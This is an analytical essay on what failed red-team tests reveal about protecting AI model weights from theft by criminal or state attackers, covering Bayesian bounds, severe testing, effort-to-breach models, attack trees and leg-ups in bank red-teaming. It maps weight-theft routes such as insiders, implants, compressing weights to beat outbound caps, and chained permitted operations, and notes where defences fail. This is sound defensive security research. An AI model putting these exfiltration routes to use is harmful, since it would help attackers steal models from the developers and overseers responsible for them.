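*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for the Bayesian side. When an event hasn't happened yet, it advises analysts to put everything they know into the prior, because a deliberately cautious bound may backfire when someone later bases a decision on it. A developer who took the upper bound of 95 percent literally would spend money as if the next attack were almost certain to succeed. Priors meant to express no opinion don't solve the problem, because they can give different answers. After one failed attempt, a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely gives an estimate of 33 percent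 for the next attempt, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 25 percent. The paper's advice is sound when analysts have relevant experience to draw on. They have very little for state attacks on model weights, and the bound at least makes that visible.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and have a constant probability of success, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* from a business statistics textbook notes. Red-team tests tend to break both conditions. The developer fixes things between tests, which lowers the success rate, and a returning team already knows the network, which raises it. A developer also can't get a large *n* by counting small actions, because 300 phishing emails blocked by one mail filter are much closer to one trial than to 300.

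Even where the conditions hold, the bound applies only to more attempts of the same kind. Thirty failed attacks without zero-days limit the chance that a thirty-first such attack would succeed, but the chance of success with a zero-day needs a separate bound.

### Whether resisting weak attackers predicts resisting strong ones

The fixed ratio of one to four may be too pessimistic. A company that patches quickly, trains its staff and reads its logs is probably also more careful about its suppliers and hiring. If so, a failed attack by testers who resemble ordinary criminals should count as some evidence that an attack by a state would also fail.

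The three-state calculation already counts resistance to the tested attacker as evidence of resistance to the stronger one. The developer gave the system a 0.1 chance of resisting the stronger attacker overall, but a 0.2 chance if it resisted the tested one. Somebody who thinks the connection is closer can start from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for the three states. A failed attack then raises the probability of the third state, in which the system resists both attackers, from 0.25 to 0.417, and repeated failed attacks can't raise it above 0.5. But the higher figure depends on a belief the developer held before the test. That belief needs its own evidence, because the red team hasn't shown that the connection is closer.

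The right evidence would be a record of many organisations that had faced both kinds of attacker, but no such record is likely to exist soon. States keep quiet about what they steal, and a company may never learn that a state tried and failed to break in. The little evidence available, such as DOT&E's finding that good outer defences often went with poor inner ones, doesn't suggest a close connection between resisting one kind of attacker and resisting the other. The penetration tester Michel (2017) writes in *The Validity of Penetration Tests* that the profession has many stories of accredited systems that were breached as soon as a later test had a wider scope. In one extreme case, the testers received two internet addresses to represent an entire cloud infrastructure. Testers are more likely to retell these stories than ones about systems that held up, so the stories can't show how often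 this happens, but they do show that a system can pass a narrow test and still have serious weaknesses just outside its scope.

How far a failed attack should change the estimate depends on which defences stopped it. Installing security updates promptly stops attackers who use published flaws but not those with zero-days. A cap on how much data can leave the network would hinder anybody trying to send terabytes over it, whatever tools they used to get in. If the cap stopped the testers, the developer has a better argument that the result applies to the excluded attacks than if up-to-date software stopped them, though a bribed employee might avoid the cap by carrying a disk out of the building.

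### What the details of a failure can add

So far, the calculation has used only whether the attack succeeded or failed. A real test produces much more information, and any detail that is more likely in one of the last two states than in the other can shift the ratio between them.

One example is how quickly the defenders caught the testers. Suppose they would catch the testers within a day 60 percent of the time if the system could resist both attackers, and 20 percent of the time if it could resist only the tested attacker. Suppose also that in the first state, the attack fails with a quick catch 5 percent of the time and without one 15 percent of the time, which keeps the overall failure rate in that state at 20 percent, as before.

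| State of the system | Before the test | After a failure with a quick catch | After a failure without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to the tested attacker | 0.5 | 0.152 | 0.172 |
| Resists the tested attacker, falls to the stronger one | 0.4 | 0.485 | 0.736 |
| Resists both | 0.1 | 0.364 | 0.092 |

A quick catch changes the ratio from 1:4 to 3:4 and more than triples the chance that the system resists the stronger attacker. Without a quick catch, that chance falls slightly, from 0.1 to 0.092, so the developer should be a little less confident in that resistance even though the red team failed. A press release announcing only the failure would omit this.

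The argument depends entirely on the assumed figures of 60 and 20 percent, which in turn depend on how the defenders noticed the attack. If security software recognised a well-known hacking tool, the catch would be about equally likely in both cases, because a state attacker would bring tools the software had never seen, and the ratio would hardly change. If an engineer questioned an unusual request to read the weight files, the catch is stronger evidence, since many thieves would have to make a similar request. If the testers had told the defenders where to look, as they sometimes did in the weapon tests that GAO reviewed, the catch provides no evidence.

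The developer may also be tempted to choose which details count after seeing the results. Mayo tells of a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a bull's-eye around each cluster of holes and shows the targets to visitors as evidence of his marksmanship. Almost any failed attack will include some detail that makes the system look secure, such as a fast alarm or a firewall that blocked thousands of probes. The developer can avoid this problem by writing down before the test which details will count and roughly how likely each would be in each state.

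### What observation can refute

Some security researchers would say that no amount of testing can show that a system is secure. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that a break-in proves a system insecure, while the absence of one may only mean that it hasn't happened yet. Herley had used the same six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't prove the password is safe, and another fifteen years wouldn't either.

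Herley concludes that the claim that a set of defences is sufficient can be tested, because one successful attack would refute it. Nothing can refute pessimistic claims such as "any system without this measure is insecure". Refuting that would require a system that lacks the measure and is known to be secure, and no observation could establish that a system is secure. People often draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that claims of security are the empty ones.

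A critic may respond to a failed red-team attack by saying that a determined state would have got in anyway. The critic may well be right, but no test result could prove this claim wrong, so the critic needs to support it with other evidence, such as past thefts by states from similar companies. Herley assumes that people can recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, but a developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen, because stealing a file leaves the original in place. The developer may then go on believing that its defences suffice.

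Herley also explains why it is hard to credit a defence that an attack never reached. Passengers have the same voyage with or without lifeboats unless the ship sinks. Similarly, a test that ends at the perimeter has the same result with or without controls deeper in the network.

Even a mathematical proof of security depends on assumptions about what an attacker can do. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel. Researchers had formally proved that information could flow between its parts only as the security policy allowed, but the proof covered flows through storage. Five years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a processor flaw that violated the proven property by leaking information through another route. A red team's rules of engagement limit its result in a similar way, except that the excluded routes are known from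 the start.

Herley's partial remedy is to state what would prove a claim false. Claims about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" don't do this, because nobody can ever say that an attacker was sufficiently motivated. A claim such as "Eight testers using published flaws will not gain a foothold in six weeks" can be tested. The asymmetry doesn't justify treating all unbroken systems alike. Herley accepts that probabilities are very useful in practice once one assumes realistic limits on attackers' abilities, knowledge and costs.

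### Severe tests and the badness-ometer

In Mayo's own account of evidence, if a method had little or no chance of revealing a flaw in a claim, passing it is "bad evidence, no test". If the method was very likely to reveal a flaw and revealed none, the claim has passed a severe test and the result is evidence for it. Mayo (2025) keeps the same requirement in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, where the test must probably have found the claim false if it were false.

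A red-team exercise can test one claim severely and still be worthless as a test of another. If the system does not resist the tested attacker, the exercise in the example has an 80 percent chance of showing it, so it is a reasonably severe test of the claim that the system does. The claim that the system resists the stronger attacker could be false because only the stronger attacker can get in, and the exercise has no chance of revealing that. Mayo reaches the same verdict as the Bayesian analysis, in which the failure left the last two states at one to four, but does so without priors.

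Mayo also distinguishes whether a claim is probable from whether it has been well tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before experiments tested the claim well in 2012. Similarly, a developer may have good engineering reasons to believe that a state couldn't reach the model's weights, such as keeping them on machines with no network connection. Those reasons may justify a high prior, but the failure of a red team without physical access doesn't strengthen them.

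*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* objects to Mayo's definition by constructing a case in which one result counts as good evidence for two rival hypotheses. The objection is serious for the general theory but doesn't affect the definition's use here. A failed attack is certain in both of the last two states, so it isn't a severe test of either against the other.

Security practitioners make the same point more bluntly. In *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, McGraw (2006) compares penetration testing of software to a meter whose scale runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". A bad reading is informative, but the best possible reading means only that the software passed some tests. McGraw was referring mostly to automated tools that run a fixed set of attacks against a program. *Software Security: The Badness-ometer*, a book excerpt on a Princeton University blog, explains that such simple tests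 can't find most flaws in a program's design and code. They work better on networks, because experts know how a firewall or a mail server should be set up and can check whether it is.

In *ddj: beyond the badnessometer*, a mailing-list post from the same year, the security consultant nash e. foster objected that good testers follow what real hackers are doing, so their attacks resemble the ones a company will face. According to foster, their tests can also support modest positive statements, such as that an application is not open to known, automatic attacks. McGraw mostly agreed, but still thought testing was a bad way to start working on software security.

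Foster's point holds for the tested attacker, since a rise from 0.5 to 0.833 is much more informative than "who knows". McGraw's scale fits the stronger attacker better, because even an unlimited run of failed attacks leaves the corresponding probability at 0.2 or less.

### Effort to breach

In practice, an attacker's chance of getting in rises with the work they put in, but the three-state calculation treats each attacker as either able or unable to get in. Reliability engineers measure how long a machine runs before it fails, but time is a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which combines money, hours, skill and experience. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach,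 then *R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*) is the probability that the system withstands an attack that uses effort *e*.

The simplest version assumes that each unit of effort has the same small chance of success, regardless of how much effort came before. Then *R*(*e*) = exp(−*λe*), where *λ* is the rate of breaches per unit of effort. The hypothetical developer's test used 12 person-months and produced no breach. Setting exp(−12*λ*) equal to 0.05 gives *λ* ≈ 0.25, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the average effort to breach is at least four person-months.

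That is very little compared with the effort of the attackers on RAND's scale. Testers would have to fail for about 130 person-months to show, with the same confidence, that an OC3 syndicate spending 30 person-months would have a less than even chance of success. For an OC4 operation of 1,200 person-months, they would have to fail for about 5,200 person-months, or more than 430 years of one person's work. Both figures are based on the assumption that the real attackers use only the methods the testers were allowed.

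Littlewood and colleagues doubted the simple version for several reasons. Attackers try their best ideas first, which lowers their success rate over time, but they also learn about the system, which raises it. Nobody knew whether the two effects cancelled out. The formula also treats many small attacks as equivalent to one large attack with the same total effort. That seems wrong for red teams, since thirty teams with two weeks each may all try the same easy things and stop. And some systems might survive unlimited effort, which is impossible under the formula. Littlewood and colleagues suggested starting with systems that need only modest security, because reliability engineers had made little progress in measuring extremely high reliability.

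Experiments have given the simple version some limited support. In *Security intrusion process*, Jonsson and Olovsson divided an attack into learning, standard and innovative phases. The times between breaches in the standard phase seemed to follow the exponential pattern, but they expected success to be less likely in the innovative phase. A six-week test restricted to published flaws may never get beyond the standard phase. A state's main advantage is that it has already done the innovative work.

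The excluded vectors also make effort harder to add up. Littlewood and colleagues count bribery, blackmail and planted code as attacks, but the effort takes a different form in each. The effort in a bribe is the amount of money offered, which the attacker spends all at once, while the effort in planted code comes before the system is running. Neither can be converted into months of hacking, so each method needs its own curve. A red team that is not allowed to offer bribes has put no effort into bribery, and *R*(0) is 1 for every system, including one whose staff would sell the weights for a thousand dollars.

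## Splitting the attack tree into tested and untested paths

If each method of attack needs its own measurement, a developer needs a way to combine the measurements. The usual tool is an attack tree, a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into alternative routes, and each route into the steps it requires. The developer can mark which steps a red team tried and which the rules barred, then calculate what the failed attempts imply for the whole system.

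### How an attack tree works

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the idea with a safe. The goal, opening the safe, is at the top. Below it are four ways to do that: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. These alternatives form an OR node because any one of them is enough. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which forms an AND node because the thief must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. The steps at the ends of the branches are called leaves.

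The analyst gives each leaf a value and works up the tree. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs as much as all its children together. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay so that the bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the person instead.

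Schneier described the method informally, and *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines it mathematically. The paper treats a tree as a list of attacks, called an attack suite, in which each attack is a collection of leaves that the attacker must carry out. Its example, a tree for getting a free lunch, has several layers but reduces to six attacks, such as ordering a meal and leaving through the bathroom window. Two trees that look different are equivalent if they reduce to the same list.

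The definition also determines when the arithmetic is valid. Adding at AND nodes and taking the minimum at OR nodes works because addition distributes over the minimum. For example, 4 + min(6, 0) equals min(4 + 6, 4 + 0). The answer therefore doesn't depend on how the analyst drew the tree.

Other sensible-looking calculations fail this condition. Mauw and Oostdijk's counterexample is the cost of defence, where the defender blocks the step that is cheapest to block in each attack and adds up the costs. Suppose blocking an outbound link costs $2 million and stops two different attacks, and every other step costs more to block. The total is $2 million if the analyst draws the link once, as a step the two attacks share, but $4 million if the analyst draws the attacks separately. A developer can therefore use a tree to estimate an attacker's effort, but shouldn't use the same method to budget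 its defences.

### A lower bound on effort

A failed attack gives, at best, a lower bound on effort, meaning that the attacker needs at least this much work. Lower bounds combine in the same way as costs. The developer takes the minimum across OR branches and the sum across AND steps, and enters zero for any step without evidence. If *b*(*c*) is the bound for step *c*, the bound for the whole system is

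*B* = min over all attacks *A* of ∑ *b*(*c*), summed over the steps *c* in *A*.

If no *b*(*c*) exceeds the true effort for its step, no route's total exceeds the true effort for that route, so *B* can't exceed the effort of the easiest attack. Zero is a safe default because effort can't be negative. A zero means that the developer has no evidence that the step is hard, not that it has evidence that the step is easy.

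Zero may also be nearly right for a state, because a state can reuse tools it has already built. The person-months on the tree should therefore include only the work this operation adds, and an exploit left over from an earlier operation adds hardly any.

### A worked tree

The invented developer's eight testers spent 12 person-months trying to gain a foothold with published flaws. Suppose the developer then pays for two more tests and gives the testers some access at the start of each. In one, testers start with an ordinary employee's account and fail to reach the weights in six person-months. In the other, testers start on a machine that can read the weights and fail to move a copy out in four person-months. Assume for now that both teams had tools as good as the stronger attacker's, and that the months they spent are the minimum each step needs.

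The stronger attacker has three routes. The network route starts with a foothold gained from outside. The insider route starts with a recruit who can already read the weights. The bypass route uses an implant or close access to take a copy of the weights without sending it over the developer's network.

| Route | Steps, with the lower bound for each in person-months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Foothold (0, since the rules barred zero-days) + reaching the weights (6) + moving a copy out (4) | 10 |
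| Insider | Recruiting someone with access (0) + moving a copy out (4) | 4 |
| Bypass | Implant or close access (0) | 0 |
| Whole system | The smallest of the three totals | 0 |

The bound for the whole system is zero, even though testers spent 22 person-months on attacks that failed. The bound is higher for the tested attacker, who can use only published flaws and has no access to the insider and bypass routes. The only route left to that attacker has a bound of 22 person-months, including 12 for the foothold.

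Now suppose that other evidence supports a bound of five person-months for the bypass route. The bound for the stronger attacker becomes the smallest of 10, 4 and 5, which is 4. This bound comes from the insider route, even though nobody has tested recruitment, because an untested step adds nothing to a route's total but the other steps still count. The whole system loses its bound only when an entire alternative route is untested.

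### What the tested figures depend on

The 6 and the 4 count only if the testers at those steps had the stronger attacker's tools. If the team with the employee's account could use only published flaws, an attacker with a zero-day might cross the same network in an afternoon. The 6 would then become 0, and the network route would fall from 10 to 4. If the team at the last step had the same restriction, the 4 would also become 0, and both the network and insider routes would fall to 0.

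Even an unrestricted commercial team may be too weak. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with security leaders, says that no commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 attacker. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, so they have no obvious reason to understate what such services can do.

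The months also measure the testers' effort, which may be more than the step requires. The testers failed after six person-months, but another team might succeed in two. Under the constant-rate assumption that Littlewood and colleagues started from, a failure lasting six person-months supports, with 95 percent confidence, an average required effort of at least 2.0 person-months. A failure lasting four supports only 1.3. With these figures, the network route totals 3.3 and the insider route 1.3, so even with 5 for the bypass route, the figure for the whole system falls from 4 to 1.3. These are bounds on averages, so a lucky attacker could need less. Adding figures also weakens the confidence, because if each of two figures has a 5 percent chance of being too high, the chance that at least one is too high can reach 10 percent.

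A figure should be lower still if the team left work unfinished. Gekker and colleagues want red-teaming specifications to cover weaknesses that testers find but can't exploit during the engagement. If the team found such a weakness in its last week, an attacker with a suitable exploit could start from there.

### Steps that every route must pass

The network route and the insider route both end with moving a copy out, so an attacker using either one needs at least 4 + min(6, 0) = 4 person-months, however weak the earlier steps are. If the bypass route also included this step, the bound for the whole system would be 4 person-months even if the developer knew nothing about footholds, recruits or implants, because every route would then include the same well-tested step.

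Because the weights are so large, the outbound connection is a natural candidate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, proposes keeping the weights in isolated networks whose hardware limits how fast data can leave. The cap is meant to hold "even if other mechanisms are bypassed or detection fails". If the weights take up two terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes per second, a full copy takes about 231 days, whichever exploit the attacker used to get in.

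This figure is in days, however, while the tree is in person-months. Once a program is sending out data, waiting takes the attacker almost no labour, so the cap helps only if somebody notices the leak within those 231 days. The attacker may also be able to shrink the file. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), compression can cut the time from months to days for an attacker who smuggles out the weights in a model's responses to fake accounts. The paper doesn't consider hardware defences, but the same reasoning applies to a cap. A better compression method could make a test result for this step out of date, even if the developer changed nothing.

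Some routes also avoid the cap. The draft standard assumes that the weights are much larger than anything that needs to leave, and sends bigger transfers out on encrypted physical media. Staff therefore have an authorised way to carry large amounts of data out of the building, which a thief may be able to use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a different defence at the same step: checking a server's answers, with the aim of stretching a theft from minutes or hours to days or years. The paper assumes that the attacker can't use side channels such as timing, upload the weights through a developer's laptop or steal the device that holds them. A developer relying on this defence would still need separate evidence about those methods.

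To cover the bypass route as well, the protection would have to stay with the weights wherever they go. Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computation with them and release only the answers. Even the best existing protected processors rely on dozens of other components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights, so an attack tree would show them as an OR node with dozens of branches. With the module, a thief who hacked the server, bribed a technician or stole the hardware would face the same device. But the module is probably several years from production, and it wouldn't by itself stop an attacker from training an imitation on the model's answers.

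### Evidence for steps nobody tested

Four kinds of evidence can replace some of the zeros: design reviews, formal proofs, incident records and structured expert judgement.

A design review can cover equipment that testers have no permission to attack. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed Nitro, the system Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to keep its own staff out of customers' data. AWS claims that even its most privileged staff cannot get at this data. NCC Group found no gaps in Nitro that would compromise AWS's security claims, and no indication that an employee could gain such access to any host. A developer that rents servers from AWS could use this as evidence about one untested step, in which a bribed AWS administrator logs in to the machine that holds the weights.

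But the review judged Nitro against AWS's own claims. A technician who can spend hours alone with the hardware is a different threat, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial AI chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. Engineers can also install a sound design badly, as GAO's weapon testers often found. In practice, a review splits the leaf into smaller ones but doesn't produce a number of person-months for them. "Bribe an administrator" might become "bribe an administrator and find an unknown flaw in Nitro" or "bribe a technician and tamper with the hardware", and each of these needs its own value.

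**Formal proof** is the strongest evidence where it applies, because it covers every case within its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has tried. Gekker and colleagues suggest verified network equipment that guarantees an upper limit on how much a machine can upload, and they expect AI coding agents to make such proofs cheaper. A proof lets the developer enter infinity for that leaf of the attack tree, but only if they also add a branch, starting at zero, for the case where one of the assumptions is false. Spectre, for example, broke an assumption of the proof for seL4. *Bridging Threat Models and Detections* (2025), which applies formal verification to attack trees, warns that formal verification "cannot compensate for incomplete or imprecise modeling".

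Incident records are a good source of branches for an attack tree. *How hard can it be?* (2024) builds attack trees from campaigns recorded by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods. In the Wocao campaign, the attackers could gain initial access through either of two published flaws or by combining two steps.

The records are much less useful for raising a figure. If thieves completed a step in three person-months, others might still have done it in one. A lack of recorded thefts doesn't help much either. RAND notes that most advanced intruders persist for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Gekker and colleagues add that AI companies have few channels for sharing incidents, so companies often don't learn of an attack on another company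 until it happens again.

The public record gives a developer little reason to enter a value above zero for recruitment. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get American IT jobs, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

Experts can estimate any step, including those that would be illegal to test. RAND collected scores for each attack vector, showed the experts its tentative results, asked for corrections and then held workshops. It disregarded scores that existing evidence directly contradicted. But most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the published scores are rough averages. They also measure likelihood rather than effort, so a developer can't convert them into person-months.

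An average is the wrong figure for a lower bound. Suppose that five experts estimate the bypass route at 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 person-months. The average is 9.4, but if the lowest estimate is right, the route needs only 2. The 5 person-months in the worked tree would be reasonable as the lowest estimate from experts who had studied a detailed design review, but too high if it were their average.

### Missing branches

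Adding a branch to a tree can lower the bound but never raise it, so forgetting an attack can only make the system look safer than it is. Schneier accepts that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack". *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) likewise says that calculating the smallest sets of steps that succeed is useful only if the tree adequately represents the possible attacks.

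Taken strictly, this objection rules out any unconditional bound. A complete tree would include a branch for attacks nobody has thought of. The developer has no evidence about that branch, so its value is zero, and so is the value of the whole tree. The developer can limit the claim to the routes it has drawn, or it can rely on a common step that unknown routes would also have to pass. For example, a thief who finds a new way into the network still can't get two terabytes through a hardware cap any faster.

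More ordinary omissions are easier to find by comparing the tree with someone else's list, and RAND's 38 vectors are a suitable one. *Attack Trees* (2014), a textbook chapter with the same title as Schneier's article, recommends using trees to organise threats found by other means as well as to find new ones.

| RAND's categories | Where they fit in the worked tree | What the tree leaves out |
|---|---|---|
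| Unauthorised code, stolen credentials, attacks on access control | Foothold and reaching the weights | Nothing obvious |
| Bypassing the security system | Reaching the weights | A less secure copy stored elsewhere, perhaps with no outbound limit |
| AI-specific attacks | Partly the network route | Reconstructing the model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Partly the bypass route | A wiretap that captures the weights as they travel between sites |
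| Physical access | Bypass route | A military takeover |
| Supply chain | Bypass route | A vendor that already holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | Insider route | Pressure on the whole organisation, or access that the organisation approved |

Each of these omitted routes enters the tree at zero, so the bound of 4, which the developer gained from evidence about the bypass route, falls back to zero until there is evidence about these routes too. Some will be quick to deal with, for example if a review confirms that the developer encrypts the weights whenever it moves them between sites. The developer may decide to leave out others, such as a military takeover, but should then say so.

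The comparison can't show that a tree is complete. RAND describes its list as illustrative and assumes there are other vectors that security experts don't know about. The right list also depends on what the attacker wants. RAND's sequel on protecting research know-how identifies 44 vectors.

### Shared flaws and combined methods

Adding up the effort for each step along a route assumes that work on one step doesn't help with another. Suppose the controls on reading the weights and on sending data out use the same login system. An attacker who breaks that system has completed both steps, so the network route may need only 6 person-months instead of 10.

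In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) study trees in which the same step appears in several places. They prove that finding the smallest successful attack in such a tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree, although theirs tends to work well in practice. They also show that the simple bottom-up calculation still gives the right answer if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged, which is true of taking the maximum but not of adding.

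The developer can therefore use a more cautious rule that counts only the largest figure in each route instead of the sum. The attacker must do at least that much work even if one flaw opens everything else. Under this rule, the network route falls from 10 to 6 and the insider route stays at 4. The bypass route is at 5, so the figure for the whole system is still 4.

Defenders can also make shared flaws less likely. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Gekker and colleagues argue that requiring two people to approve a sensitive action works because they tend to make different mistakes, but two AI agents trained on similar data may both fall for the same trick. An analyst therefore shouldn't count two such agents as separate obstacles.

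Attackers can also combine routes that the tree presents as alternatives. A recruited receptionist can't read the weights, but can plug in an infected device and tell the attacker who does have access. The testers who failed for six person-months had nobody inside to ask. The combined route needs its own line on the tree, with 0 for recruiting the receptionist, 0 for reaching the weights with inside help and 4 for moving a copy out. The total is 4 because this route still includes the last step.

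Combinations of attacks can also defeat the last step. An employee who manages the outbound limit might raise it, and a test that barred recruiting employees would not have covered this. Thiergart and colleagues describe a technical version called a composition attack, in which an attacker extracts data by chaining operations that the system permits individually. They write that current implementations of AI chip security have no mechanism to prevent it. The developer can add the combinations it considers most likely, but the tree will not contain every possible one.

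### Trees drawn to flatter

A developer can improve the result without improving its security, most easily by changing the goal at the top of the tree. If the goal is "a remote attacker steals the weights", the tree no longer includes the insider and bypass routes, and the bound rises to 10.

The mathematics doesn't prevent this. Mantel and Probst (2019), in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, point out that definitions such as Mauw and Oostdijk's describe the attacker's actions but don't connect them to the goal. A calculation can be correct even if the routes on the tree don't lead to the goal. Mantel and Probst also ask what should count as success, for instance whether the attacker must achieve the goal permanently or only for a moment. For model weights, the developer has to decide whether an encrypted copy or nine tenths of the file counts as success, because every route looks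 harder if neither does.

Another trick is to count the same work more than once. The developer could split "reaching the weights" into logging in, finding the server and opening the files, then enter the same six person-months for each. The step would then appear to need 18 person-months. A reader can check for this by comparing the total on the tree with the person-months the testers worked.

Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add attacks, and repeating this for several months if necessary. Having an outsider draw the tree before the test would be better still, because nobody yet knows which branches will look embarrassing. Schneier also suggests using a tree to list the assumptions behind a system's security. For example, the email encryption program PGP may be secure only if nobody has bribed its programmers. The zeros on the invented developer's tree are also a list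 of assumptions, and publishing them would be more informative than publishing the total.

### When splitting the tree helps

Splitting the tree seldom turns a restricted test into a useful bound for the whole system. The four usual exclusions nearly always leave at least one complete route without evidence, which makes the bound zero. The split can give a useful bound if every plausible route passes through the same step and testers with good enough tools have attacked that step. Few developers can claim this today, because implants and close access can avoid the outbound network.

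The method is more useful for deciding what to examine next. Suppose the developer has evidence for a figure of 5 on the bypass route, so that the bound is 4. Raising the figure for reaching the weights from 6 to 60 would take years of more testing and leave the bound at 4. Evidence that recruitment takes even one person-month would raise the bound to 5. More evidence about recruitment would then not raise it further unless the developer also found evidence for a higher figure on the bypass route.

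Splitting the tree also shows how much the results depend on where a test starts. The figures of 6 and 4 came from teams that started with access granted by the developer. The original team had to break in from outside using published flaws, and its six weeks would have left every step on the stronger attacker's tree at zero.

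## Giving testers the result of a forbidden step

The rules may forbid testers from using a zero-day or recruiting an employee, but the developer can still give them the access that the forbidden step would have gained. The testers then continue from there to show how well the remaining defences hold. Both follow-up tests in the worked attack tree did this, one starting from an employee's account and the other from a machine that could read the weights.

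In an assumed-breach test, the testers have this access from the start. A leg-up is help they are given during the test, when they reach a step they can't or aren't allowed to perform.

### Assumed-breach tests

The essay *Don’t include social engineering in penetration tests* (2017) describes a simple version. The company picks an employee, gets their permission and keeps the choice secret. At some point the employee gives the testers their login details, and the testers proceed as if they had tricked the employee into revealing them. The security team might have 24 hours to notice. After that, the employee emails the team to report a suspected phishing attack, so the company can still test its response if detection has failed.

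The essay recommends this because real trickery can hurt people. One tester broke an engineer's car window to steal a laptop, and another followed an employee home about half a dozen times, until she called the police. These are one practitioner's stories, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. But a simulated compromise avoids the risk, and the same user account can also represent a malicious insider.

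In a private test of this kind, the developer and the testers agree on the access beforehand, and no outside body has to approve it. The report should describe that access under "starting position", the third line of the form that identifies the tested attacker.

### Leg-ups in tests of banks

Financial regulators have written detailed rules for leg-ups. TIBER-EU is a European framework for red-team tests of banks and other financial firms. A small control team inside the firm runs the test, and a test manager from the supervising authority oversees it. The testers try to reach agreed targets, called flags, and the firm's defenders don't know a test is under way.

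Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the testers' plan lists the leg-ups they may need and sets milestones. If the testers miss a milestone, the control team provides the planned leg-up. Leg-ups outside the plan need approval from both the control team and the test manager. The bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) adds that the plan should state what each leg-up involves, who grants it, by when and how. Settling these details in advance avoids delays and makes it harder for a firm to withhold help once it sees the testers getting close.

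*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* made similar rules binding on financial firms that must undergo "threat-led penetration testing", the EU's legal term for these tests. It allows a leg-up when testers can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative, including when they lack time or resources. The active phase must last at least 12 weeks, twice as long as the invented developer's first test.

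CBEST, which the Bank of England has run since 2014, also calls a leg-up "de-chaining". Under the *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the firm and the testers discuss de-chaining if progress is slow, and they need the regulator's agreement to do it. If the firm fixes a serious flaw that researchers found while preparing the test, the testers can simulate the flaw as though it were still open. At the end, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. This is only a judgement, but it would be useful to anyone reading about a failed attack.

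### Scripted effects in military exercises

Military exercises have a control group called the white cell. Its members can announce an effect that nobody has carried out, such as the loss of a network, and the participants continue from there. C4ISRNET's *What goes into validating a cyber team* (2017) describes an exercise in which a white cell controller set each team's pace. At least three observers sat with the participants and entered the participants' actions in a database, and assessors could replay the network activity.

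Table-top exercises depend even more on discussion. In the US Department of War's *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), one team carries out a military mission on paper, an opposing team plans cyberattacks against it, and a leadership team completes the exercise. This takes few resources and lets the teams explore attacks that would be too destructive to attempt. But it doesn't show whether an alarm would have sounded. A scripted effect is therefore weaker evidence than a leg-up, after which testers still have to get past real controls.

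Restrictions can also change what attackers in an exercise choose to do. *2011 Information Assurance Assessments*, from IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found that attackers increasingly gathered intelligence instead of disrupting networks, partly because of limits on what they could attempt.

| Procedure | Who decides | When help comes | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
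| Assumed-breach test | Developer and testers | At the agreed starting point | Whatever the contract requires; ideally, the exact access |
| TIBER-EU | Control team and test manager | At a missed milestone, or when testers are stuck | A log entry, and a list in the testers' report |
| EU standard | Control team and the authority's test managers | When testers can't advance and have no reasonable alternative | Possible leg-ups in the plan; those used in the testers' report and the summary report |
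| CBEST | Firm and testers, with the regulator's agreement | When progress is slow | Criteria in the plan, and a note in the test report |
| Military exercise | White cell | When the script or the controller calls for it | Observers' entries and a replay of network activity |

### Substitutes for the four vectors

*TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023), from Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, matches each example of a leg-up with what it compensates for, such as a zero-day or a recruited insider. The same approach works for all four excluded vectors in a test of weight security.

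| Barred step | Access that stands in for it | What the test then measures | What stays unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | Permission to run a program on the machine that the flaw would have exposed | Detection of the intruder's next moves; containment, meaning whether the intruder can spread | The flaw's price, how long it would stay secret, and whether using it would raise an alarm |
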